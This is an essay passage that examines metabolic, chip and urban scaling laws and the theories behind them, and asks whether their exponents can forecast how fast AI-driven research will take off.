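Defenders of the 3/4 law can accept most of this variation and still argue that the exponents cluster around 3/4, and some evidence supports them. Glazier reports that 146 exponents from a 1983 compilation, covering various groups of animals and single-celled organisms, have a mean of 0.738 (95% confidence interval ±0.018). Farrell-Gray and Gotelli (2005), in *Allometric exponents support a 3/4-power scaling law*, analysed 22 published exponents and also favoured 3/4. Isaac and Carbone (2009), in *Metabolic scaling and energy equivalence are not universal but scale-dependent*, found an average of 3/4 across more than 2,000 species, although the exponents differed significantly, mostly between orders.

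The mean depends partly on which animals biologists have chosen to study. Vertebrates account for 72% of the relations in the 1983 compilation, which includes ten for perching birds alone.

Even if the mean is right, the interval of plus or minus 0.018 describes only how well we know the average, and a forecaster needs to know how far the next case might be from it. With 146 exponents, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the exponents are roughly normally distributed, 95% of them should lie between about 0.52 and 0.96. For a thousandfold increase in mass, energy use would increase 36-fold at the low end of that range and about 760-fold at the high end.

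The variation between groups matters little for predicting the resting metabolic rate of a newly discovered mammal. Biologists have measured hundreds of mammals, and a line through those species will usually predict the new one's rate to within a factor of two, because many of them are close to it in size and ancestry. Even the wide range of exponents, from 0.52 to 0.96, applies only to other groups of the same kind, such as a family of beetles that nobody has measured yet. An AI research program isn't such a group, so the average gives no reason to expect its exponent to be near 3/4.

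Glazier's later review, *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, argues that the law fits the broadest comparison worst, although some defenders say it applies best across many groups and a huge range of sizes. Average energy use per gram varies by a factor of less than 100 between groups whose average body masses span about 14 orders of magnitude, while an exponent of 3/4 would predict a factor of about 3,000.

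*Linking scaling laws* (Hatton, 2019) reports much the same pattern among organisms with nuclei. Metabolic rate follows a 3/4 slope within some groups, but the slope across all of them is close to 1. The two results are compatible if groups with larger bodies also have higher lines, meaning more energy use at a given mass. Suppose two groups each have a slope of 3/4, typical members of the second are 10,000 times as heavy, and its line is ten times as high. Going from the first group to the second then multiplies energy use by 1,000 because of size and by 10 because of the higher line. The total increase is a factor of 10,000, the same as the increase in mass, so the slope between the groups is 1.

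### Forecasting when the design changes

A developer who trains larger and larger versions of one AI model can measure how performance changes with size, much as a biologist can within one order of mammals. AI systems that do AI research would also change the design, including the training methods. A new design can move the whole line up or down, change its slope, or both. Extrapolating the old exponent assumes that the line and its slope stay the same, which is an odd assumption when the research aims to find better designs.

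Applying one group's exponent to another could produce an estimate that is too high or too low. If DeLong's exponents are right, a forecaster who had seen only bacteria would use an exponent of 1.96 and expect a cell 1,000 times as heavy to use about 760,000 times as much energy. If the larger cell were a protist on a line with a slope of 1, starting from the same point, the true factor would be 1,000. Someone who had studied only animals and applied their exponent to bacteria would expect far too small an increase in energy use. Variation in biological exponents is therefore a reason to forecast a wider range of takeoff speeds, but not a slower takeoff.

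Hatton's result also shows how diminishing returns within each design can coexist with constant returns across designs. Krier's suggestion about new paradigms in AI research has the same form. Makarieva and colleagues propose a similar pattern in evolution, in which a group's energy use per gram falls as its members evolve larger bodies, until a new group with a higher rate replaces it. They suggest that warm-blooded animals may have displaced some cold-blooded ones in this way. This account is speculative, but it is at least as natural a biological analogy for AI research as Kleiber's law.

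It still doesn't yield a forecast, which would require knowing how often AI research will produce a new design and how much better each will be than the last. The biological data contain neither number. Evolution took billions of years to get from bacteria to mammals, through a process unlike a research program, and we can't infer how long each step took from the slope of a line through surviving species.

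## Theory: explanations of the three-quarter exponent

An exponent is more useful to a forecaster who knows its cause, because the cause determines which other systems should have the same exponent. Biologists and physicists have proposed several explanations for Kleiber's 3/4 exponent. The best known is a theory about blood vessels that Geoffrey West published in 1997 with the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist.

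### Deriving 3/4 from blood vessels

*Life's Universal Scaling Laws* (West and Brown, 2004) reduces the theory to three postulates: the vessels reach all living tissue, the smallest vessels are the same size in every species, and natural selection has minimized the energy needed to pump blood. *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (Savage, Deeds and Fontana, 2008) sets out the full derivation.

Suppose the aorta splits into n branches, each of those splits into n more, and so on until the blood reaches the capillaries, the smallest vessels. After N rounds of branching, there are N_cap = n^N capillaries.

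The vessels have to reach all the tissue, and this determines their relative lengths. A vessel of length l supplies a region with a volume proportional to l³. Its n branches together supply the same region, so each supplies 1/n of the volume and is n^(−1/3) times as long as the parent. With eight branches, each would be half as long as the parent.

The radii follow from reducing energy loss. The heart pumps blood in pulses, and a pulse partly reflects at a junction unless the branches together have the same cross-sectional area as the parent vessel. If they do, each of the n branches has 1/n of the parent's area and n^(−1/2) times its radius.

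A vessel's volume is proportional to its length times the square of its radius. Moving one level closer to the heart therefore multiplies the volume of each vessel by n^(1/3)·n = n^(4/3) and divides the number of vessels by n, so each level holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the next level down. If one capillary has volume V_cap, all the levels together hold

V_blood = V_cap·N_cap·[(n·N_cap)^(1/3) − 1] / [n^(1/3) − 1]

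In a large animal, the −1 in the first bracket hardly matters, so blood volume grows as the 4/3 power of the number of capillaries.

The theory assumes that blood volume is proportional to body mass, M, which agrees with measurements. Capillaries are the same in every species, so each one supplies the same amount of oxygen per second, and metabolic rate, B, is proportional to the number of capillaries, N_cap. Therefore M is proportional to B^(4/3), or equivalently, B is proportional to M^(3/4). An animal with eight times as many capillaries has 16 times the blood and 16 times the body mass.

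If the total cross-sectional area stays the same at every junction, the network holds as much blood as a bundle of capillary-width tubes, one for each capillary, each running all the way from the heart. A larger animal needs more tubes and longer ones, so its blood volume grows faster than its number of capillaries.

### Measurements of real vessels

Some of the theory's assumptions are approximations. For example, it assumes that every capillary is the same number of junctions away from the heart, but blood passes through fewer junctions to reach the heart muscle than to reach the foot. West, Brown and Enquist also claimed that minimizing energy requires vessels to split into the same number of branches at every level. Savage and colleagues show that it doesn't, so the theory has to assume this separately.

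The rule for lengths has less support. *Testing Foundations of Biological Scaling Theory Using Automated Measurements of Vascular Networks* (Newberry, Ennis and Savage, 2015) used software to measure vessels in magnetic resonance scans of 20 people, and analysed 1,240 vessel segments that showed no sign of measurement error. The theory requires every branch to be narrower and shorter than its parent. All the branches were narrower at 82% of junctions, but all were shorter at only 35%.

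If radii shrink by a factor of n^(−a) and lengths by a factor of n^(−b) at each junction, blood volume grows as the (2a + b) power of the number of capillaries, and the metabolic exponent is 1/(2a + b). Newberry and colleagues estimated a and b in four ways that should all give the same result in an ideal network. The last column below shows the metabolic exponents calculated from their estimates.

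| Source of the estimate | a (radius) | b (length) | Metabolic exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, large vessels | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Balance of sizes at each junction | 0.49 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Ratio of each branch to its parent | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Frequency of each vessel size | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Size against number of endpoints downstream | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

The radii are fairly close to the theory's predictions, but the lengths are not. These vessels cover only about a tenfold range of radius in a single species, so the values in the last column are not predictions for mammals in general. One of the four methods gives 3/4, although its radius and length both disagree with the theory.

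These vessels are near the heart, where errors in the length rule matter most because, in the derivation above, the vessels there hold most of the blood. This weakens the possible defense that nobody expected the rule to be accurate near the heart.

### The test on animals of finite size

In 2004 the biologists Kozłowski and Konarzewski called the model "mathematically incorrect". Brown, West and Enquist replied that the critics had misread it. Savage and colleagues think the two sides partly misunderstood each other, because many people took the theory to predict an exponent of exactly 3/4, which it does only for an infinitely large animal.

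Blood has to slow down before it can release its oxygen. If the total cross-sectional area of the vessels never changed, blood would move as fast in the capillaries as in the aorta. West, Brown and Enquist therefore kept the total area constant only across junctions between large vessels. In small vessels, friction with the walls wastes more energy than reflected pulses do, and the least energy is lost when the radius shrinks by a factor of n^(−1/3) at each junction, where n is the number of branches each vessel splits into. The total area then grows at each junction and the blood slows.

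With this second ratio, every level holds the same amount of blood. A network made only of such vessels would have a blood volume almost proportional to its number of capillaries, and a metabolic exponent close to 1.

The theory places the change between the two kinds of vessel at a fixed distance from the capillaries, 24 levels up if every vessel splits in two. A shrew then has 25 levels and a person about 34, so most of the levels in a human body are of the kind that doesn't produce 3/4. For animals of finite size, the prediction becomes

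M = c0·B + c1·B^(4/3)

where c0 and c1 are both positive. The first term matters most in small animals and pulls the exponent towards 1. The second takes over in large ones and pulls it down towards 3/4. With the published settings, the local exponent should fall from about 0.93 in a shrew to about 0.81 in a person.

The curve for real mammals bends the other way, with a local exponent that rises from 0.57 to 0.87. Savage and colleagues also built model mammals ranging from shrew to whale and fitted a straight line to them. The slope was 0.81, outside the 95% confidence interval of every exponent that they knew of for basal metabolism in mammals. West and Brown had expected the exponent to move away from 3/4 in small mammals and said biologists had observed this. But their theory requires a larger exponent in the smallest mammals, and in a graph caption in the same article they mention evidence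 of a smaller one.

The theory can be repaired in more than one way. If large-vessel branching applied throughout the network, c0 would be negative and the curve would bend in the right direction, but the blood would never slow down and the exponent could never rise above 3/4.

Kolokotrones and colleagues tried three other changes. First, they relaxed the rule for the shape of large vessels. This changed the exponent that very large animals approach, but the curve still bent the wrong way. Next, they moved the transition between the two kinds of vessel to a fixed number of levels from the heart. This corrected the direction of the bend, but the model fit almost as poorly as the original. Finally, they placed the transition at a fixed fraction of the way from the heart to the capillaries, and this version fit nearly as well as their quadratic curve.

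They proposed this version because they had already seen the bend, so its good fit is only weak evidence for it. They say a more detailed calculation of energy losses is needed to show whether this version is physically realistic. The model that made 3/4 famous therefore fails the test, but vessel networks could still be the cause of the scaling.

### Rival explanations

Jayanth Banavar and colleagues published a network argument in 2010 that doesn't need fractal branching. The volume of blood in an animal equals the flow per second times the time that blood takes to cross the network. Flow is proportional to B. If animals keep the same shape, the distance is proportional to M^(1/3), so the time is proportional to M^(1/3)/v, where v is the speed of the blood. Setting blood volume proportional to M gives

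B ∝ v·M^(2/3)

If blood moves at the same speed v in every animal, metabolic rate B scales as body mass M to the power 2/3. Banavar and colleagues instead make v proportional to the width of the tissue region that one capillary supplies, which is proportional to (M/B)^(1/3). Substituting this into B ∝ vM^(2/3) gives B ∝ M^(3/4) and v ∝ M^(1/12).

Both network theories predict that the time blood takes to circulate grows as M^(1/4), so measuring that time can't distinguish them. West, Brown and Enquist predict that blood moves through the aorta at the same speed in all mammals and that its path lengthens only as M^(1/4). Banavar and colleagues predict that the path lengthens as M^(1/3) and that blood moves about three times as fast in an animal a million times heavier. Measured speeds in the aorta rise roughly as M^0.07, which is closer to Banavar's prediction, but a small measurement error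 could produce or hide such a weak trend. Better data on path lengths would be a stronger test.

Other theories add together processes that scale differently. Ballesteros, Martinez and colleagues (2014), in *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling*, propose

B = a·M + b·M^(2/3)

The first term is the energy that cells use, which is assumed to be proportional to body mass. The second is the energy that escapes as heat through the body's surface. With mass in grams and B in kilojoules per hour, the best fit for mammals has a = 0.0016 in the first term and b = 0.079 in the second, which makes the two terms equal at about 120 kilograms. The formula fits 637 species as well as the quadratic curve does, with one fewer adjustable number.

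Ballesteros and colleagues also used the physics of heat loss to estimate that b would be about 0.1 if an animal lost all its energy as heat. The fitted value is 79% of that, so they concluded that mammals put the other 21% of their energy to use. The biochemical estimate is similar, since cells capture about 42% of the energy in glucose and then use roughly half of that.

The fit is impressive, but the physical explanation is doubtful. An adult at rest isn't growing or doing work on its surroundings, so the energy its cells use also ends up as heat. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) defines metabolic rate as the rate at which an organism releases heat, which leaves no separate share for useful energy. Dynamic energy budget theory derives the same formula for growing animals of a single species by a different argument, so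 the formula could be right even if this explanation is wrong.

The direction of the bend doesn't show which explanation is right either. Any sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents gets steeper with size on logarithmic axes, because the term with the larger exponent makes up a growing share of the total. Painter, for example, gets a rising slope by adding up tissues such as brain, skin and muscle, in a model without blood vessels. The vascular theory predicts a bend in the wrong direction because it writes body mass, rather than metabolic rate, as the sum.

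Small mammals would be a better test. The formula of Ballesteros and colleagues never gives a local exponent below 2/3. At 10 grams it gives 0.68, while the quadratic curve gives 0.60. Existing data are too noisy to distinguish the two. Dodds and colleagues fitted the 81 species below 32 grams in Heusner's collection and got a slope of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.03.

Glazier's metabolic-level boundaries hypothesis has the same two limits, 2/3 for processes that depend on surface area and 1 for those that depend on volume. Where an animal falls between them depends on its metabolic level, meaning how intensely its tissues use energy. In a hibernating animal, the body's surfaces can easily exchange enough heat and materials, so energy use follows the amount of tissue and the exponent is close to 1. At a higher resting level, the surfaces limit energy use and the exponent falls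 towards 2/3. During hard exercise the exponent rises again, because the muscles' demand for energy is proportional to their volume.

Glazier's hypothesis fits the higher exponents of hibernating and exercising mammals, and the lower exponent of crustaceans in warm water. Such changes are harder to explain with a theory based only on the layout of the vessels, since the layout is the same whether an animal is resting or running. Measuring the same individuals at several levels of activity would therefore be a good way to test the two explanations against each other. Glazier's hypothesis also has difficulty explaining exponents outside the range it predicts, such as 0.46 for shrews and their relatives and 1.11 for young cotton rats.

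Craig White had earlier argued for an exponent of 2/3 with Seymour. In 2022 he and other colleagues proposed that the exponent results from natural selection on how animals grow and reproduce over their whole lives. An animal can use energy to grow or to reproduce, and selection favours the combination that leaves the most offspring. In their model, the scaling of metabolic rate with mass evolves together with growth and reproduction, and none of the three drives the others. If they are right, the exponent should evolve when the best schedule for growing and reproducing changes, even if the layout of the vessels doesn't. Breeding animals for early or late reproduction over many generations could test this.

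Nobody has settled what explains the three-quarter exponent. In *Metabolic scaling*, Agutter and Wheatley (2004) reviewed the models of their time, had serious reservations about all of them, and suspected that no single model would fit every case. More than twenty years later, Ilker and colleagues still describe the cause of metabolic scaling as one of the great open questions of biology.

### One principle for mammals and computer chips

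*Energy and time determine scaling in biological and computer designs*, a Royal Society paper by Moses, Bezerra and colleagues (2016), makes the strongest case for applying a biological mechanism to technology. Melanie Moses, a computer scientist, had also worked on Banavar's 2010 argument. She and her colleagues propose that natural selection and chip designers both minimize the product of the energy a system uses and the time it takes to deliver and process resources. By this measure, a chip is ten times better if it is either ten times faster or ten times more energy-efficient.

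In mammals the resource is oxygen, and each capillary supplies a region of tissue that uses it at a fixed rate. Minimizing energy times time would by itself give the familiar radius ratio of n^(−1/2). But blood has to slow down, and its supply has to match what the tissue uses. Moses and colleagues calculate that a ratio of n^(−11/24) meets both requirements. They then add the energy that drives the blood to the energy the tissue uses. The total is a sum of two power laws, so the curve bends in the right direction.

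The model fits mammals only slightly better than other models do. Its mean squared error is 0.0271, compared with 0.0287 for the finite-size vascular theory and 0.0277 for one of that theory's modified versions. A ratio of n^(−0.40) would fit better than the predicted n^(−0.46). Moses and colleagues call theirs the only model so far that produces the curvature naturally, but Painter and Ballesteros had already published formulas that do.

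The predictions for chips start from different conditions than those for mammals. A larger mammal has more capillaries of about the same width, whereas engineers fit more transistors on a chip by making them smaller. If a chip of fixed area has N transistors, the width of each is proportional to N^(−1/2). The energy to switch a transistor is proportional to its width, so switching all N takes energy proportional to N·N^(−1/2) = N^(1/2). The energy to send signals along the wires also grows as N^(1/2) if most signals travel only short distances.

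The time in the model is the delay in the wires. A wire's delay is its resistance times its capacitance, which is proportional to the square of its length-to-width ratio. When engineers shrink length and width by the same factor, the delay doesn't change. Smaller transistors switch faster, but signals take just as long to reach them. The model therefore predicts that power grows as N^(1/2) and that the number of computations per second grows in proportion to N.

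Moses and colleagues compared these predictions with data from chips whose transistor counts span about six orders of magnitude. For 523 microprocessors, power grew as the 0.495 power of the number of transistors (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.53), almost exactly as predicted. For 100 Intel chips, the exponent for computing speed was 1.11 (1.07 to 1.15), above the predicted 1. Over a millionfold increase in transistors, that difference makes speed grow about 4.6 times more than predicted.

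They conclude that engineers slightly outperformed the theoretical optimum. But a design can't beat a true optimum, so either the model leaves something out or the data are biased. They suggest the data may be biased because people are more likely to run speed tests on high-end chips.

The model ignores leakage power, the energy that transistors lose even when idle, which has become a growing share of what chips use. It also treats chip area and voltage as constant, although chips have become somewhat larger and voltage fell by a factor of five while transistor counts rose a millionfold. The energy per switch depends on the square of the voltage, so this fall should have reduced power by a factor of 25, enough to lower the exponent by about 0.23. Since the measured exponent is still almost exactly 1/2, other factors that the model omits must have pushed it back up, so the close match supports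 the theory less than it appears to.

Even if the theory is entirely right, an exponent found in animals can't be assumed to hold for machines. With Kleiber's exponent of 3/4, a millionfold increase in transistors would raise power about 32,000-fold. The model's exponent gives a thousandfold increase, close to what happened. The principle of minimizing energy and time might apply to both animals and machines, but to get a prediction from it, Moses and colleagues still had to add facts about chips, such as their flat layout and shrinking parts.

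The chip results don't support a general rule of diminishing returns either. If computing speed is proportional to N and power to N^(1/2), a chip that uses twice the power does four times as many computations per second.

### Different causes with the same exponent

An exponent of 3/4 can come from a fractal network in which blood always moves at the same speed, or from a network without fractal branching in which blood moves faster in larger animals. A straight line fitted to the formula of Ballesteros and colleagues has a slope of about 0.72, which many biologists would have rounded to 3/4. An exponent of 2/3 also has several possible explanations. It follows from heat loss through the skin, and from Banavar's network if blood speed is constant. The vascular theory also gives 2/3 for a flat organism, because vessels that fill a sheet shorten by a factor of n^(−1/2) at each branching instead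 of n^(−1/3).

Finding the same exponent in two systems is therefore weak evidence that they work in the same way. The evidence is even weaker when the measurements are too noisy to distinguish 0.72 from 0.75, or when people have looked at many systems and reported only the ones that match.

Knowing why a scaling law holds also shows where it should stop holding, which a good fit to the data can't show on its own. In the model of Moses and colleagues, power grows as N^(1/2) because transistors shrink as their number rises. Once transistors can't shrink any further, adding more takes more area and longer wires, and the exponent should change. Moses and colleagues also compare the move to multi-core chips with the origin of multicellular animals. That comparison is much more speculative, partly because it relies on DeLong's three exponents for bacteria, protists and animals.

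The same problem would arise with a measured exponent for AI research. Suppose research output rose as the 3/4 power of the number of AI agents. If the agents were losing time passing results to one another, faster communication could raise the exponent and speed up progress. If they were running out of good ideas, faster communication would make little difference. The forecast would therefore depend on which cause produced the exponent.

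## Growth equations for animals and cities

A scaling exponent relates size to a rate, such as energy use or economic output, but forecasting growth also requires knowing how that rate feeds back into size. Geoffrey West and his colleagues modeled this feedback first for animals and then for cities, using nearly the same equation. It predicts that animals stop growing at a maximum size, while cities grow ever faster and without limit.

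### Why animals stop growing

West, Brown and Enquist (2001), in *A general model for ontogenetic growth*, treated an animal's growth from embryo to adult as a problem of budgeting energy. Energy arrives at a rate proportional to m^(3/4), where m is the animal's current mass. The animal can spend it on maintaining the cells it has or on making new ones. Every cell costs the same to maintain, so upkeep is proportional to m, and growth gets whatever is left:

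dm/dt = a·m^(3/4) − b·m

The number a reflects how much energy the animal takes in, and b reflects how much each cell needs, both relative to the cost of building new tissue. When the animal doubles its mass, its supply of energy rises by 68% but its upkeep rises by 100%. Upkeep eventually catches up, and growth stops at the mass M where the two are equal:

a·M^(3/4) = b·M, so M^(1/4) = a/b and M = (a/b)^4

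The animal gains mass fastest at (3/4)^4, or about 32%, of its final mass.

As in the economic models that Ord discusses, diminishing returns alone don't stop growth here. With no upkeep (b = 0), mass would grow without limit, eventually as the fourth power of time. The ceiling exists because upkeep rises with a higher power of mass than supply does. Anyone who uses the animal model to argue for a ceiling on AI therefore has to identify a form of upkeep that grows faster than the resources available to meet it.

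The final mass is also sensitive to the exponent. If supply grows as m^α, with α below 1, the final mass is (a/b)^(1/(1−α)). A 10% increase in a raises the final mass by 33% when α is 2/3, by 46% when it is 3/4, and by 159% when it is 0.9.

Growth curves are a poor way to tell which exponent is right. Banavar, Damuth and colleagues plotted the same animals' growth with an exponent of 2/3 alongside the original curves. With 2/3, growth is fastest at 30% of final mass instead of 32%, a difference that would be hard to detect in real animals. The 3/4 exponent is also doubtful because it comes from comparing adults of many species, while the equation follows one animal as it grows. Within a species, the exponent can change with age, as it does in cotton rats.

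### The same equation with an exponent above 1

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo, West and colleagues (2007) applied the idea to cities, using data from the United States, China and Europe. They tried to define each city as a single labour market, meaning an urban core plus the places many people commute from. They then fitted a power law, Y = Y0·N^β, where N is the city's population and Y is the quantity of interest.

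| Quantity | Cities | Exponent β (95% interval) | Increase when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 331, US | 1.27 (1.25–1.29) | 141% |
| Serious crimes | 287, US | 1.16 (1.11–1.18) | 123% |
| Economic output | 295, China | 1.15 (1.06–1.23) | 122% |
| Total wages | 361, US | 1.12 (1.09–1.13) | 117% |
| Household electricity use | 377, Germany | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) | 100% |
| Length of electrical cables | 380, Germany | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) | 83% |
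| Gasoline stations | 318, US | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | 71% |

Infrastructure grows more slowly than a city's population, and household needs grow in proportion to it. Wages, inventions and crime, which depend on people interacting, grow faster. According to Goff's literature review *Urban Scaling* (2026), Luís Bettencourt later derived an exponent of 7/6 for such social quantities.

To turn this into a forecast, Bettencourt and colleagues assumed that a city spends its resources on supporting its residents, at a cost of R per person per year, and on adding new ones, at a cost of E each. This gives

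dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

This equation has the same form as the animal one. But if β is above 1, resources per person rise as the city grows, so its percentage growth rate rises too. Suppose β is 1.15 and upkeep is small enough to ignore. Each doubling of the population then takes about 90% as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes nine, and the population goes through infinitely many doublings in about 101 years, which is called a finite-time singularity. Including upkeep changes the date and means that a city below a certain size can't support its residents and shrinks.

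Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a city runs out of resources before its population can become infinite, and that it then stagnates and collapses unless a major innovation resets the equation with new parameters. A larger population reaches the next singularity sooner, so innovations have to keep arriving faster. They estimate that a large city has a few decades between resets, but the intervals shorten only gradually. With β at 1.15 and everything else equal, a city ten times as large needs its next innovation about 30% sooner.

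The historical evidence for the model comes from New York, whose population went through successively shorter periods of accelerating growth. An exponent of 1.09 fits the lengths of these periods well. But this is only one city, and a model that allows new parameters after every reset could fit many other histories.

West's warning on The Great Simplification of a "socioeconomic heart attack" comes from this argument. Physics Today's *an intriguing take on complexity*, a review of West's book *Scale*, reports that he also draws on a 2001 paper by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette about finite-time singularities in world population and economic data. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* extends the city result to whole civilizations, as a possible explanation for why we see no sign of aliens.

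None of this implies a slow AI takeoff. In West's account, growth accelerates until either it breaks down or another innovation arrives, and AI systems that do research would presumably make innovations easier to produce.

### Curves that fit equally well

In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, Shalizi (2011) reanalysed the economic output of 366 US metropolitan areas. A power law fitted to total output had an exponent of 1.12 and an R² of 0.96, in line with the 2007 results. But large cities produce more mainly because they have more people, so R² would have been 0.94 even if output per person were unrelated to city size. When Shalizi fitted the law to output per person, R² fell to 0.24. The law's predictions of output per person were typically off by about 26%, compared with 30% when the same value was guessed for every city.

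Other curves fit about as well. R² was 0.23 for a logarithmic curve, 0.26 for a logistic curve, which levels off in large cities, and 0.29 for a flexible curve with no fixed formula. Shalizi also generated artificial cities from the logistic curve and fitted a power law to them. This typically gave an exponent of 1.12 and an R² of 0.96, the same as for the real cities, so the power law would have fit just as well even if the logistic curve were the true one.

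In the growth equation, these curves imply very different futures. A power law leads to a singularity. With the logistic curve, output per person stops rising, and the population settles into growth at a steady percentage rate. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, worked out the logarithmic case, in which the population grows like an exponential of an exponential, so growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. They add that nobody could easily distinguish this from the power law until just before the singularity. That is a good answer for the logarithmic curve, since the question is whether growth accelerates. The logistic curve is a bigger problem for their argument, because it removes the lasting acceleration.

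They also argue that the logarithmic curve gives absurd results for small towns. Fitted to US cities, it predicts no patents in places with fewer than about 200 people. Fitted to Brazilian metropolitan areas, it predicts no murders in places with fewer than 14,454 people, though smaller municipalities do have murders. The power law does better there. The objection is reasonable, but data from small towns can't show what happens in the largest cities, where the explosion is supposed to occur.

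### Where a city ends

City exponents also depend on where researchers draw the boundaries. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues, 2013) defines cities in England and Wales as groups of small electoral districts, of which there are 8,850. The researchers joined neighbouring districts above a chosen population density, then added districts that sent enough commuters to the resulting city. They produced more than 20,000 maps of cities by varying the thresholds.

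Most quantities, including total income, grew in proportion to population however city boundaries were drawn. The result for patents varied with the minimum city size. The exponent was above 1 among cities with at least 10,000 people, but the data for cities with at least 50,000 were compatible with an exponent of exactly 1.

Bettencourt and colleagues (2013) show that badly drawn city boundaries can hide a real scaling effect. Suppose the true exponent is 1.15 and a researcher merges two cities of a million people each. The merged city has twice the output of one of the original cities, whereas a single city of two million would have 2.2 times that output. Income data can also mislead, because governments transfer money from richer cities to poorer ones. In the United States, the exponent is about 1.06 for personal income but 1.12 for net earnings.

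Transfers may explain part of the English result, but it is hard to attribute it to the choice of boundaries, because income scales the same way under thousands of ways of drawing them. England and Wales may be unusual. Arcaute and colleagues suggest that London, a world city in a relatively small country, may distort the whole system. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) contrasts the linear scaling of income there with the superlinear scaling in the United States. Even one exception counts against the claim that the law holds in every urban system, and a forecaster who extends the law to AI relies on it being that general.

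In *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016), Leitão, Miotto and colleagues tested 15 data sets with five statistical models that made different assumptions about how cities scatter around the power law. The data were incompatible with nearly all of the models, so the researchers mostly had to judge which one fitted least badly. They concluded that four quantities scaled linearly, four superlinearly and three sublinearly, but couldn't classify the other four. The exponent for cinema attendance in European cities was 1.46 or 1.00, depending on the assumed scatter.

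As with mammals, the exponent depends heavily on how much weight the small cases get. Half of Brazil's population lives in 201 of its 5,565 municipalities, but an ordinary fit on logarithmic axes counts every municipality equally. For AIDS deaths in Brazil, the exponent is 0.61 in a model dominated by small municipalities and 1.04 in one that weights each person equally.

Support for superlinear scaling was strongest for economic output, which had an exponent above 1 in all three data sets that measured it. The best-fitting values were 1.04 for Brazil, 1.11 for the United States and 1.13 for a group of mostly rich countries. Ignoring upkeep, the time to the singularity is about 12 times the first doubling time with an exponent of 1.13, and about 37 times with an exponent of 1.04. Patents scaled linearly in both data sets that included them. That is awkward for anyone who uses cities as a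 model of AI research, since patents are the closest of these measures to research output.

Goff still finds strong evidence that some quantities grow faster than city population, which seems right for economic output in many countries. But *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) concludes that scaling laws have not yet produced the promised unified theory of cities.

### Large cities and growing cities

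The growth equation could still be wrong even if its exponent were correct. The exponents come from comparing different cities at about the same time, but the equation assumes that a city that doubles in size will become as productive as cities already twice as large. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) reports that such predictions fail.

Shalizi gives a reason they might fail. Highly specialized services need a large pool of customers, so they concentrate in a few big cities and serve the smaller ones from there. In the 133 US cities with complete data, city size had no detectable effect on output per person once Shalizi accounted for the shares of four industries: information and communications, finance, professional services and company management. If this explanation is right, attracting specialists can move a single city up the hierarchy,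 but not all cities at once.

A defender of the scaling law could reply that size attracts the specialists, so controlling for them hides a real effect of size. Shalizi thinks it implausible that adding people to a city would automatically change its industries. Comparing different cities can't settle this, because it doesn't show what happens when one city grows.

Long records of city populations allow a more direct test. If β is above 1 and the other parameters are the same everywhere, larger cities should grow at a higher percentage rate. In *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026) used satellite data to follow cities in 99 countries from 1975 to 2025. Dirk Helbing worked on both this paper and the 2007 one. In less urbanized countries, cities of more than a million people grew 7.3% faster than the national average. In more urbanized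 countries, they grew at the average rate. Similarly, in US census records going back to 1850, large cities had an early growth advantage that later mostly disappeared.

The study measured population, not output, so it doesn't refute the finding that large cities are more productive. But the singularity requires higher productivity to keep producing faster growth, and that link seems weak or missing in mature urban systems. Musso and colleagues don't identify the cause, but their candidates include slower migration from the countryside, congestion and the cost of housing.

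The city equation assumes that upkeep per resident is constant, but the 2007 paper reports that housing costs rise faster than population. If total upkeep grew as the 1.2 power of population and resources only as the 1.12 power, the city would stop growing at some maximum size, as an animal does.

Higher output in large cities also need not mean faster technological progress. *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?* (Turner and Weil, 2025) distinguishes between two effects of large cities, which make production more efficient and may also make inventors more productive. Only the effect on inventors changes how fast technology improves, so AI forecasters cannot infer the pace of technological progress from an exponent for wages or output alone.

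### How the chosen domain decides the forecast

The growth equation can give almost any long-run forecast, depending on the exponent. Every system in the table below starts at size 1 with twice the resources it needs for upkeep, and initially grows at 10% a year. The systems differ only in the exponent for resources.

| Exponent | Where it might come from | Size after 5 years | Size after 40 years | Long run |
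|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Surface area of mammals | 1.53 | 5.2 | Levels off at 8 |
| 3/4 | Kleiber's law | 1.56 | 7.1 | Levels off at 16 |
| 1 | Income in England and Wales | 1.65 | 55 | Grows exponentially |
| 1.15 | Economic output of Chinese cities | 1.72 | About 100,000 | Becomes infinite after 46 years |

After five years, the largest system is only 12% bigger than the smallest, so even fairly good early data might not reveal which exponent applies. A forecaster who uses an exponent from mammals will predict a ceiling, and one who uses an exponent from cities will predict an explosion. The scaling laws don't show which choice is right, because each describes only its own domain. A closer fit to the mammal data would not be evidence that AI research grows the way mammals do.

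Superficial resemblance is also a poor guide to how something scales. In 2007, Bettencourt and colleagues thought their conclusions about cities "very likely" extended to corporations. But according to Physics Today, West later found that the key attributes of companies typically scale sublinearly, somewhere between organisms and cities. An AI developer is a company usually located in a city, so either the company forecast or the city forecast could be applied to it.

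A shared mechanism would be a better reason for choosing a domain. The usual explanation for the city exponents is that people who live close together interact more. Hanson's *City Travel Scaling* quotes an example from West's book in which 1,600 people a month visit a part of Boston from four kilometres away, but only 400 from eight. AI agents don't have to travel to work together, so an exponent that depends on travel doesn't obviously apply to them.

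To predict whether growth will level off or explode, a forecaster would need to know whether adding AI researchers makes each one more or less productive, and how the cost of running them changes as their number grows. Someone who had these facts about AI research would no longer need the exponent from animals or cities. Without them, the two laws are a reason to take both outcomes seriously, but almost no reason to favour either.

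## Replication times of organisms and machines

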